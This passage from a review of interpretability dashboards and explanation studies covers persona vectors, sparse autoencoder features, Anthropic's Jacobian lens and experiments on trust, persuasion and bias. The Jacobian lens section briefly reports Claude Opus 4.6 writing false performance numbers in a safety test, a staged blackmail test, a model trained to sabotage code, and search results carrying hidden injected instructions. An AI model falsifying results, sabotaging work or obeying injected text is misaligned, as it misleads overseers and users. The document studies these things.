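The result is the persona vector, *b*. To score a new system prompt, the program takes the activations at its last word or punctuation mark, *a*, and measures how far they extend in the direction of *b*:

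$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

With only two activations, *b* might be (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If *a* is (2, 1), the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. A negative score would point towards the opposite trait. The program then rescales each score by the highest or lowest value from deliberately extreme prompts and shows the results as wedges of a circular chart. The eight pairs of traits include empathetic and unempathetic, sycophantic and honest, and hallucinatory (inclined to invent information) and truthful.

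The chart appears before the conversation starts, so it is a forecast. To check it, Karny and colleagues had Haiku write prompts that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 5, then measured how closely the scores followed the levels. The share of the variation in scores that the requested level accounts for (R²) ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity. It was only 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination, although sycophancy and hallucination are among the traits that matter most for safety.

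Even the 0.90 figure measures only how well the score fit what the prompt asked for, not how the chatbot later behaved. A chatbot prompted to "always tell the truth" could score high for truthfulness and still invent facts. Karny and colleagues also used these fits to choose which layer to read, which tends to make the fits look better. They noticed that shorter prompts produced stronger scores even when the meaning was the same, so a user could change the chart by deleting a redundant sentence.

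### Did the forecast help?

Karny and colleagues recruited 80 people online to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each person wrote a system prompt and predicted their bot's traits. Then 42 people saw the chart, while the others saw only definitions of the traits. Both groups had ten minutes to talk to their bots and could revise the prompt.

| Measure | Without the chart | With the chart | p-value |
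|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of different prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 | .783 |
| Average number of messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 | .452 |
| Reached the personality they wanted (out of 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 | .315 |
| Trust in the chatbot at the end (out of 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 | .042 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the chart had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05, and only final trust met that threshold. The finished chatbots had similar trait scores in both groups, and people who saw the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They still rated the chart's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again 6.05.

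Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart significantly increased trust, but their figures give little support for this. The group that saw the chart trusted its chatbots slightly more even before seeing it, and the rise in trust from start to finish did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). The difference at the end may therefore partly reflect who was in each group. The questionnaire analysis also compared the groups in ten ways. If these comparisons were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if the chart had no effect. A larger study might still find an effect, but higher trust would be an improvement only if the chatbots deserved it.

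The other main claim is that people misjudged their chatbots on 11 of 15 traits. The researchers left out toxicity because nobody's prompt registered as toxic. On average, people expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the chart showed. Karny and colleagues see this as evidence that users need such a tool. However, they compared people's predictions with the chart's scores, not with what the chatbots said. If the chart understated empathy, someone who correctly expected an empathetic chatbot would count as mistaken.

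The two scales may not match either. People placed their ratings between two opposite traits, while the program scaled its scores against extreme prompts, so "quite empathetic" need not have the same value on both. People's predictions rose and fell with the scores for all 15 traits, but this could happen even if the scales didn't match. The platform saved every conversation, so independent raters could have judged how empathetic or sycophantic the chatbots were, and those ratings could have been used to test whether the chart or its users predicted this better.

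One participant's experience suggests that the chart sometimes gives a useful warning. They had asked for truth and honesty, the chart showed that these were not a priority, and the bot then gave false information. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy to reveal the chart's benefits, since most sensible prompts for a supportive chatbot would work. Their experiment cannot show whether the chart would help someone designing a riskier chatbot.

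### Information the model holds but does not use

A probe can accurately read a property that has no effect on the answer. If someone writes "my husband and I want to repaint the kitchen", a probe may be able to guess the user's gender from the model's activations, because the words provide clues. The advice on paint would still be the same for anyone. A dashboard that showed "female, 85%" next to the answer would wrongly suggest that the advice depended on gender.

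A display of a chatbot's internal state may track something that has no effect on the chatbot's output. Researchers test for this by changing the internal state and seeing whether the output changes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Before Claude answered, their readout showed "soccer". When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude answered "rugby".

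The same information inside a model can affect one task and not another. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

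This makes the effects of TalkTuner's controls harder to interpret. Setting gender to 0% female changes the activations along one direction, but the model may hold related information elsewhere, as it evidently did with Spanish. If the answer stays the same, the user cannot conclude that gender had no influence on it. A changed answer is more informative, although a strong enough push can also produce behaviour the model would not show in normal use.

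### Labels on internal features

TalkTuner and the persona chart show properties that their designers chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders can find others. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies one to a model that sorts news articles by topic. The model had 768 activations for each word or part of a word, and the autoencoder represented them with 8 active features out of a possible 6,144.

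The features have no names, so a person or a language model usually looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label, such as "sports statistics". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a chatbot dashboard could use these features to help people spot errors, or warn them when a feature relevant to safety becomes active.

A label based on the texts that activate a feature may not describe how the feature affects the answer. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 250 features of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. They recorded which words activated each feature, then artificially strengthened the feature and recorded which words became more likely in the output. For 215 features, they could reliably describe both the activating words and the effect on the output, and the two descriptions differed for 70.7%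 of these.

| Relation | Share | Words that activate the feature | Words it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Construction materials | Mortar, limestone, blocks |
| Different but related | 63.7% | Tourism | Malibu, Kauai, Puglia |
| No established connection | About 7% | Progress | Whilst, enquiry |

Most differences between what a feature responds to and which words it makes more likely are mild. Someone who saw the label "tourism" would not be surprised to learn that the feature makes the names of holiday destinations more likely. Other differences could mislead people more. One feature responds to the word "alone" and makes the words "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel" more likely. A dashboard might label it "being alone" without showing that it pushes the answer towards harsh language.

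The exact percentage comes from one small model and depends on where Liu and colleagues drew the line between the same meaning and a related one. They used a language model to help draw that line, then reviewed the results. The practical remedy for a dashboard is to show both descriptions: "responds to mentions of being alone; makes strongly negative words more likely".

### Warning lights that stay off

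A label also does not show how often a feature misses the thing it is named after. A dashboard might have a "harmful request" light based on a feature that activates only for some harmful requests. The examples used to choose the label would all be real harmful requests, so checking them would not reveal the ones the feature misses.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test of how reliably a feature activates on similar text. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activated it.

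Of the 1,347 features that had scored highly for having a clear meaning, most responded to more than half of the similar passages, but 82 responded to half or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched passages don't explain these failures. Human judges looked at some of the new passages that had failed to activate the feature and found 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

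These 82 features are 6% of the total, but the researchers had already excluded almost four-fifths of the features they sampled, either because they were too rare to test or because they did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. Some of the most important warnings could depend on rare features. Average sensitivity was also lower in autoencoders with more features. One known reason is that a general feature can stop responding when a more specific one responds instead, so a "maths" light might stay off during a question about algebra.

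Even specialists find features difficult to work with. Kerrigan and colleagues tested their tool with five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders. Some could not interpret certain features or reproduce their behaviour with their own text. Copying a short example into the test box did not always activate the feature, because words outside the displayed extract had contributed to the original activation. Someone without training would see only the label and have little reason to question it.

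### Reading words the chatbot has not written

In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method that produces readings in words without anyone having to choose the properties or label features beforehand. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is the technical paper that describes it. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the internal pattern that tends to make the model more likely to write that word, immediately or later. Anthropic calls the collection of these patterns the J-space.

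The researchers first measure how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the activations at the last layer, and average the effect over a thousand texts. The result is a table of numbers, *J*, for that layer. To read the activations *h* at some point in a conversation, they calculate

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W \, \text{norm}(J h)\bigr)$$

*Jh* estimates what the activations would contribute at the last layer, and "norm" rescales it. *W* is the part of the model that normally turns the last layer into a score for each word, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are the reading. Calculating *J* takes work, but once the researchers have done it for a layer, each reading needs just a few multiplications.

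A display of a chatbot's internal state can sometimes show concepts that the model uses to produce its answers. Researchers asked Claude how many legs there are on the animal that spins webs, and "spider" appeared in the display, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

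Several results would interest a user who wanted a warning. The word "error" appeared while Claude was reading computer code that contained a mistake. "Injection" and "fake" appeared when it read search results containing hidden instructions meant to manipulate it. During a safety test, "manipulation" appeared as Claude Opus 4.6 wrote false numbers for a performance score.

Each reading is a single word, and people have to work out what it refers to. "Fake" appeared in at least three of Anthropic's examples. In the search results, it seemed to refer to what the model was reading. In a staged blackmail test, the researchers took it to mean that Claude had recognised the situation as artificial. In a model they had trained to sabotage code, they took it as a sign of the model's own bad intentions. Someone who saw "fake" appear next to an answer about a medicine would not know whether it referred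 to the medicine, the question or the model's own reply.

A clean list does not prove that nothing is wrong, because an influence outside the J-space could change an answer without appearing in the list. Anthropic reports that the J-space has room for only a few dozen concepts, and that more than nine-tenths of the model's internal activity takes place outside it. When the J-space was emptied, Claude almost completely lost its ability to reason in several steps, but it could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The basic lens also misses any concept that is not a single unit in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless.

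Anthropic ran the main experiments on its own models, but it also released the code and invited outside experts to comment. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. No one has yet shown that people without technical training can read these lists correctly, and the researchers' viewer, which shows a grid of words by layer and position, was built for specialists.

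### Can the public use such a display?

Members of the public can try some of these methods on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. It has an interactive demonstration of the Jacobian lens on open-weight models, and it lets visitors look up features, test them on their own text and use them to steer a model. These tools show how the methods work, but they cannot explain an answer that someone got from a commercial chatbot, because they run on different models.

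Weaver still described TalkTuner as a prototype in December 2025, and Karny and colleagues tested their chart on a research website. Anthropic's announcement offers code and a demonstration to the public but does not mention a panel for Claude users. None of these projects is therefore a commercial chatbot with a built-in display of its internal state, though some company may sell one.

The obstacle is partly access. Users of a closed chatbot receive text and perhaps a summary of its reasoning, but a probe needs the activations, which stay on the company's servers. Only the company, or someone it gives access to, could add the display. Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) renewed their call for a display that runs alongside the conversation in real time. At the workshop that Weaver describes, participants proposed giving users access to the traits a system infers about them and creating incentives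 for companies to open their models. Some also worried that malicious actors could misuse the dashboards.

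## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by giving people a task and an AI's advice, showing some of them an explanation as well, and comparing the results. In most of these experiments, explanations make people accept the advice more often. There is much less evidence that they help people tell good advice from bad.

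### Why ratings are not enough

People can be wrong about whether an explanation helped them, so asking them, though the easiest way to evaluate it, can give misleading results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants judged a language model's answers to exam problems and said after each one whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Some explanations were the model's own reasoning traces. Others came from a second model that was given only the question and the answer, with no information about how the first model had reached it. Participants said the explanation had helped for 56.5% of the reasoning traces and 83% of the second model's explanations.

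Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so participants who rejected an answer because its trace was confusing were usually right.

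People's confidence is also a poor measure of whether explanations help. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence still rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by accepting every answer.

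### Counting both kinds of mistake

A proper test counts how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, *R* the share of right answers that people accept, and *W* the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

$$\text{share of correct judgements} = pR + (1-p)(1-W)$$

Suppose people accept 60% of an AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and an explanation raises both figures to 70%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the share of correct judgements rises from 56% to 62%, although people still cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. If the AI is right half the time, the share stays at 50%. Researchers therefore include plenty of wrong answers and report the acceptance rates for right answers (*R*) and wrong answers (*W*) separately. The gap between these rates measures how well people tell the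 two apart.

Some experiments also record each person's own answer before showing the AI's, then count how often people switch. This distinguishes people the AI influenced from those who already agreed with it, but making people think first may change how much they rely on the AI.

Explanations can increase appropriate reliance by persuading people to accept advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

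### Seeing the model and missing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices. The formula used two features for some participants and eight for others, and the screen either showed or hid how each feature affected the price.

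In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of 12 more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high. People who could see the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely, even though it was more accurate than they were. People who could see either formula were also less likely to correct the two bad predictions than people who saw no formula.

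The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartments. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the difference between visible and hidden formulas almost disappeared. The note gave participants a fact about the apartment that they could assess for themselves, not an explanation of the model.

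### Explanations that persuade

Some early studies found that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those studies the AI alone had been more accurate than people working either alone or with the AI. Anything that made participants agree with the AI more often would have improved their results.

Bansal and colleagues tested people on three sets of tasks, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's advice than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

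Later studies have found much the same with other kinds of explanation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, tested four of the methods that loan dashboards use. They asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications each. One group had no AI, and another saw only the AI's prediction, confidence and past accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each, which was either SHAP contributions, an Anchors rule, counterfactuals from DiCE or similar past cases.

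SHAP did not significantly improve decisions. The effect of counterfactuals came close to the study's significance threshold of .01 (p = .015), but direct comparisons between the groups showed no significant differences. Further analysis suggested that counterfactuals made people more likely to follow correct predictions. Cau and Spano see this as promising, but they had not planned the analysis in advance, so a new experiment needs to confirm the result.

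The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect. When it was high, the odds that people agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as great. The researchers had not adjusted the confidence figures to match how often the model was right, and they saw participants follow wrong predictions that came with high confidence. A confidence percentage on a dashboard may therefore influence users more than the explanation beside it.

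Prose explanations from language models can have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### What the pooled results add

A meta-analysis combines many experiments by putting their results on one scale, usually Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If individual scores typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means the group averages differ by about 5 points.

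Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments. People working with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was more accurate. People were evidently not good enough at deciding when to overrule an AI that was usually right.

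*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers and finds a similar pattern. Teams of people and AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35).

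The update also found that AI assistance improved people's performance more when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). This is the best evidence for explanations across many studies, but it does not show that people became better at spotting errors, because it compares people who have an AI with people who have none. In the decision tasks, the AI was usually more accurate than the people, so an explanation that only made people agree with it would also improve their results.

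Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways too. Another limitation is that AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

### Exam problems that people could not check

Palod and colleagues designed their experiment for people who cannot easily tell whether a chatbot is right. They recruited high school graduates online and showed them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The language model DeepSeek-R1 had answered the problems in advance.

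Each participant judged eight answers, of which four were right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement on top of a $3 fee. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw the following:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace;
- the answer with a summary of the trace, by GPT-4o mini;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, from a model told to explain why the answer was correct, even if it was wrong;
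- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not.

The paper reports the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of all judgements that were correct. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted follows from these:

$$W = R + 1 - 2 \times \text{share of correct judgements}$$

With no explanation, for example, the share is 0.609 + 1 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533, or about 53%. The paper also reports this share directly in another table, and the two figures never differ by much more than one percentage point.

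| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. Compared with no explanation, one-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, and two-sided explanations led them to accept fewer. But the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was as large with the trace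 as with the two-sided explanation, and it was smallest with no explanation.

The last column fits the conclusion even less well. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that definition, false trust was highest with no explanation, yet the paper states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it. People who saw a trace accepted slightly more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but they also accepted many more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of what they accepted.

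In a footnote, Palod and colleagues suggest that false trust was highest when participants saw no explanation because they knew too little to judge an answer on its own. If so, the explanations gave participants something useful.

All these differences are uncertain. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so the fall from 53% to 47% is a difference of about six judgements. If every judgement were independent, chance would often produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points between two groups. The true margin is probably wider because each person made several judgements. The paper gives no significance tests alongside these figures.

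If the pattern holds in larger experiments, which display is better will depend on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people still accepted answers at the rates in the table, they would judge about 73% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation, because the two-sided explanation makes them reject more right answers. A two-sided explanation would make more sense where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a dose of medicine.

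The quality of the arguments against an answer also matters. The paper reproduces the arguments against one correct answer to a calculus problem. They mostly list mistakes that someone might have made, such as a wrong sign that would lead to another of the options, without identifying any mistake in the solution. A reader who noticed this could take it as evidence for the answer, but someone who did not follow the maths might be persuaded to reject it.

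### Whether people read the explanation

An explanation can help people find an error only if they read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, in which 283 people predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants chose first on their own, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some people saw no explanation, and the rest saw the influence of each factor as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

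In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong option. Of the participants shown this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. This was the easiest case, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. But across all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation 44.8% of the time. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. A person who makes the same mistake as the AI is therefore unlikely to discover it from the explanation.

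When the AI disagreed with participants, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, which is about what they would have achieved by always following the AI.

Text explanations persuaded people most, especially those with no previous experience of AI, who switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases where it was right and 73.3% where it was wrong. People with experience switched in 51.1% and 36.9% of cases, respectively. They may have understood the text better or been more sceptical.

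Spillner and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory because they had planned the study to answer other questions. The groups that saw text and bar charts also took part in a later round with a different AI, which may explain some of the difference between formats. The finding about novices still matters for chatbots, which give text explanations to people with every level of experience.

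### When there is no agreed right answer

Persuasion is harder to assess when the task is a matter of interpretation. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to classify short news extracts as left, centre or right. Each person judged three extracts, saw GPT-4o's label with either a one-sentence or a more detailed explanation, and then judged them again. The researchers compared the answers with the political leaning that the media-rating site AllSides assigns to each extract's publisher.

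The share of participants' answers that matched the reference label rose from 68% to 76% when GPT-4o's label also matched it, and fell from 26% to 18% when GPT-4o's label did not. These changes cancelled out, so overall agreement with the reference labels stayed at 47%. Participants' confidence rose by almost the same amount in both cases.

People changed 20% of their answers after a detailed explanation and 8% after a brief one. When they had initially disagreed with GPT-4o, they switched to its label 42% of the time after a detailed explanation and 15% of the time after a brief one.

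Moving away from the reference label is not always a mistake, because a left-leaning publisher can run a neutral article. Two trained annotators working separately matched the reference labels for 90% and 82% of the extracts. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the label shown with it, because no group saw the label alone. But it shows that a longer explanation can change more people's minds without bringing their answers closer to the reference labels.

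### When checking is cheaper than redoing

Fok and Weld, whose work Palod and colleagues cite, argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. Checking the answer must also take less effort than doing the task without the AI.

Suppose a chatbot says that 8,051 is not a prime number. Testing possible factors by hand would take a while, but if the chatbot adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer in a minute. A paragraph about how the chatbot approached the problem would help much less. The multiplication proves the answer however the chatbot found it, so this kind of explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the chatbot's actual reasoning to be useful.

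Suppose a customer asks a chatbot whether a 40-page phone contract includes a cancellation fee. If the chatbot answers yes and cites clause 14, the customer can check the answer by reading that clause. If it answers no, the customer may still have to read all 40 pages, because no single clause can confirm that there is no fee.

Some of the exam results fit this account. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw no explanation judged 80% of answers correctly, so they hardly needed one. Participants who thought they could solve the problem with more time judged 47.4% correctly with no explanation, 51.8% with the summary, and 61.0% to 64.0% with a one-sided explanation, a trace or a two-sided explanation. One summary in the paper skips the main step with the words "After performing the necessary calculations", so readers cannot check it. These subgroups are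 even smaller than the full groups, so the figures are only suggestive.

Checking an AI's answer is much harder when the answer is a prediction about the future. Nobody can verify today whether a borrower will repay a loan or a student will drop out, and a chart of SHAP values does not change that. The chart can still help people check the data behind the prediction. An applicant can see that the bank has the wrong postcode, and a loan officer may know about a new job that is not in the data. The note about apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms helped in the same way, by pointing people to something they could judge without understanding the model.

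## Do explanations help people notice bias?

An AI model is biased if it systematically treats some groups of people worse than others without good reason. A dashboard could help someone notice that a model is unfair, work out what makes it unfair, or reach fairer decisions when using it. A dashboard that helps with one of these may not help with the others. In one experiment, explanations made people more likely to call a model unfair and also more likely to follow its unfair advice.

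### Why one case is not enough

Most dashboards explain one decision at a time, but bias is a difference in how a system treats groups. Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan, and the dashboard correctly gives low income as the main reason. That explanation cannot show her whether the model also refuses men with the same income.

A handful of cases is also weak evidence of bias. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to judge which applicants would repay small loans on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. US anti-discrimination law treats a gap of this size as evidence of unfairness, because the women's rate is less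 than four-fifths of the men's. But the gap in each round was only one applicant. A model that gave every applicant a 50% chance of approval, regardless of gender, would favour the men by at least one applicant in about 38% of such rounds.

A global explanation does not necessarily fix this, because it describes which factors matter to the model overall, not how each group fares. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) found that local explanations exposed unequal treatment of particular cases better than global ones did. Global explanations made people who already trusted machine learning even more confident that it was fair. The best way to expose the unfair effect of a single feature, such as race, was to show whether changing that feature would change the result, but this worked only for people who thought it unfair to use the feature at all.

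### A dashboard for a model that fails every Black man

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether a dashboard full of correct but irrelevant information can make a grossly unfair model look acceptable. They use "trust junk", a term from earlier work, to mean displays that increase trust without giving people any useful information about the model.

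Their model predicts who will pass the bar exam, which law graduates in the US take to qualify as lawyers. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. On records of 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, it is right 93.7% of the time. Predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time, because most people pass. Since the two methods differ only in their predictions for Black men, the model's lower accuracy means that most of those men passed.

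The 83 participants each judged whether eight candidates would pass, after seeing the model's prediction for each. They saw one of three displays:

- The barest display (28 people) showed the candidate's profile, the prediction, and the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model.
- The middle display (27 people) added statistics about the model's accuracy.
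- The fullest display (28 people) also added charts of how the candidate compared with others on each feature, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

The charts covered features such as grades, which suggested that the model used them. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so a participant could see that a similar Black man had passed without learning that the model would have predicted that he would fail.

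| Measure | Two plainer displays | Fullest display |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| Wrongly followed the model (share of errors) | 75.3% | 89.3% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (score) | 26.4 | 34.2 |

All three differences were statistically significant. People who saw the fullest display also trusted the model more than people who saw the barest one.

In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the most basic display raised a possible problem with race or gender, and 8 said that important information was missing. Both concerns were less common in the other groups. Only three participants, one in each group, identified even part of the rule that caused the problem, and nobody identified all of it. Two of the three named race together with family income, which the model ignored.

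The evidence on ratings of bias is weaker. People who saw the most basic display rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 out of 7, while each of the other groups rated it at 4.8. But ratings of gender bias (p = .48), bias in general (p = .16) and ethics (p = .13) did not differ significantly between groups. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

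None of the groups saw a faithful explanation of the model, so the experiment shows only the effect of irrelevant detail. It does not test whether people would miss the bias if a dashboard described the model faithfully. Designers can add irrelevant detail with good intentions, whereas fairwashing, strictly defined, is a deliberate attempt to make an unfair model look fair.

### Checks that would have exposed it

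One honest sentence about this model would have been enough: "It predicts failure for Black men and a pass for everyone else." Without that sentence, a participant could have found the rule by changing one detail at a time. For a Black man with excellent grades, the results would be:

| Change to his profile | Prediction |
|---|---|
| None | Fail |
| Higher grades | Fail |
| A better law school | Fail |
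| White instead of Black | Pass |
| Woman instead of man | Pass |

Changing one attribute at a time can show users which attribute causes the bias, as well as that the bias exists. People who used TalkTuner found biased answers in much the same way, by changing one setting. However, what users find depends on the profile they start with. If they start with a white woman, the model still predicts a pass when they change either her race or her sex, so it would look fair.

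A table of results by group would also have revealed the bias, and nobody would have had to guess where to look. It would show that the model passes 0% of Black men and 100% of everyone else, but only if it split people by race and sex together. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are Black, and half of every racial group are men. A table by sex alone would show that the model passes 90% of men and 100% of women, and a reader might conclude that it is slightly biased against men. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about accuracy, which can be equal across two races without being equal across the four combinations of race and gender.

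Even a faithful SHAP chart would reveal the problem only in some cases. With the same 1,000 candidates, the average score is 0.95, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. If SHAP fills in missing values from everybody, the bars are as follows:

| Candidate | Race | Sex | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | −0.675 | −0.275 | 0 |
| White woman | +0.025 | +0.025 | 0 |

The Black man's chart makes the discrimination obvious. The white woman's chart is just as accurate, but both of her bars would read 0.0 if the screen rounded to one decimal place.

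### When a proxy stands in for the attribute

These checks are harder when the model does not use race or sex directly. It may instead use a proxy, an input that stands in for a protected attribute (a characteristic on which decisions should not be based). If a model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, for example, the user has no ethnicity setting to change. A table of results by ethnic group would still show any difference, but only if someone had recorded people's ethnicity.

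Goyal and colleagues compared two situations. In one, participants saw each loan applicant's gender, which the model used. In the other, they saw the applicant's university instead, and the model penalised applicants from women's colleges. About half of each group, or somewhat more, also saw bars showing how each factor had affected the prediction.

After the first round, the researchers told all participants that the model had failed the four-fifths test. They also told some of those who saw applicants' universities how strongly each university was associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The researchers measured fairness as the share of women a participant approved divided by the share of men they approved.

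| Comparison | When the model used gender | When the model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation against none | More people noticed unfairness, but decisions became less fair | No more people noticed, and decisions became less fair |
| Warning, without an explanation | No significant change | More noticed if they also learned which universities were linked to women, but decisions were no fairer |
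| Warning added to an explanation | No more people noticed; approvals of women rose, but the overall measure did not improve significantly | More noticed, and decisions became fairer |
| Explanation and warning against neither | More noticed, but decisions were no fairer | More noticed, but decisions were no fairer |

In the most troubling result, shown in the first row, people who saw a bar for gender were more likely to recognise the model as unfair, yet they approved fewer women than people who saw no bars. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of challenging it.

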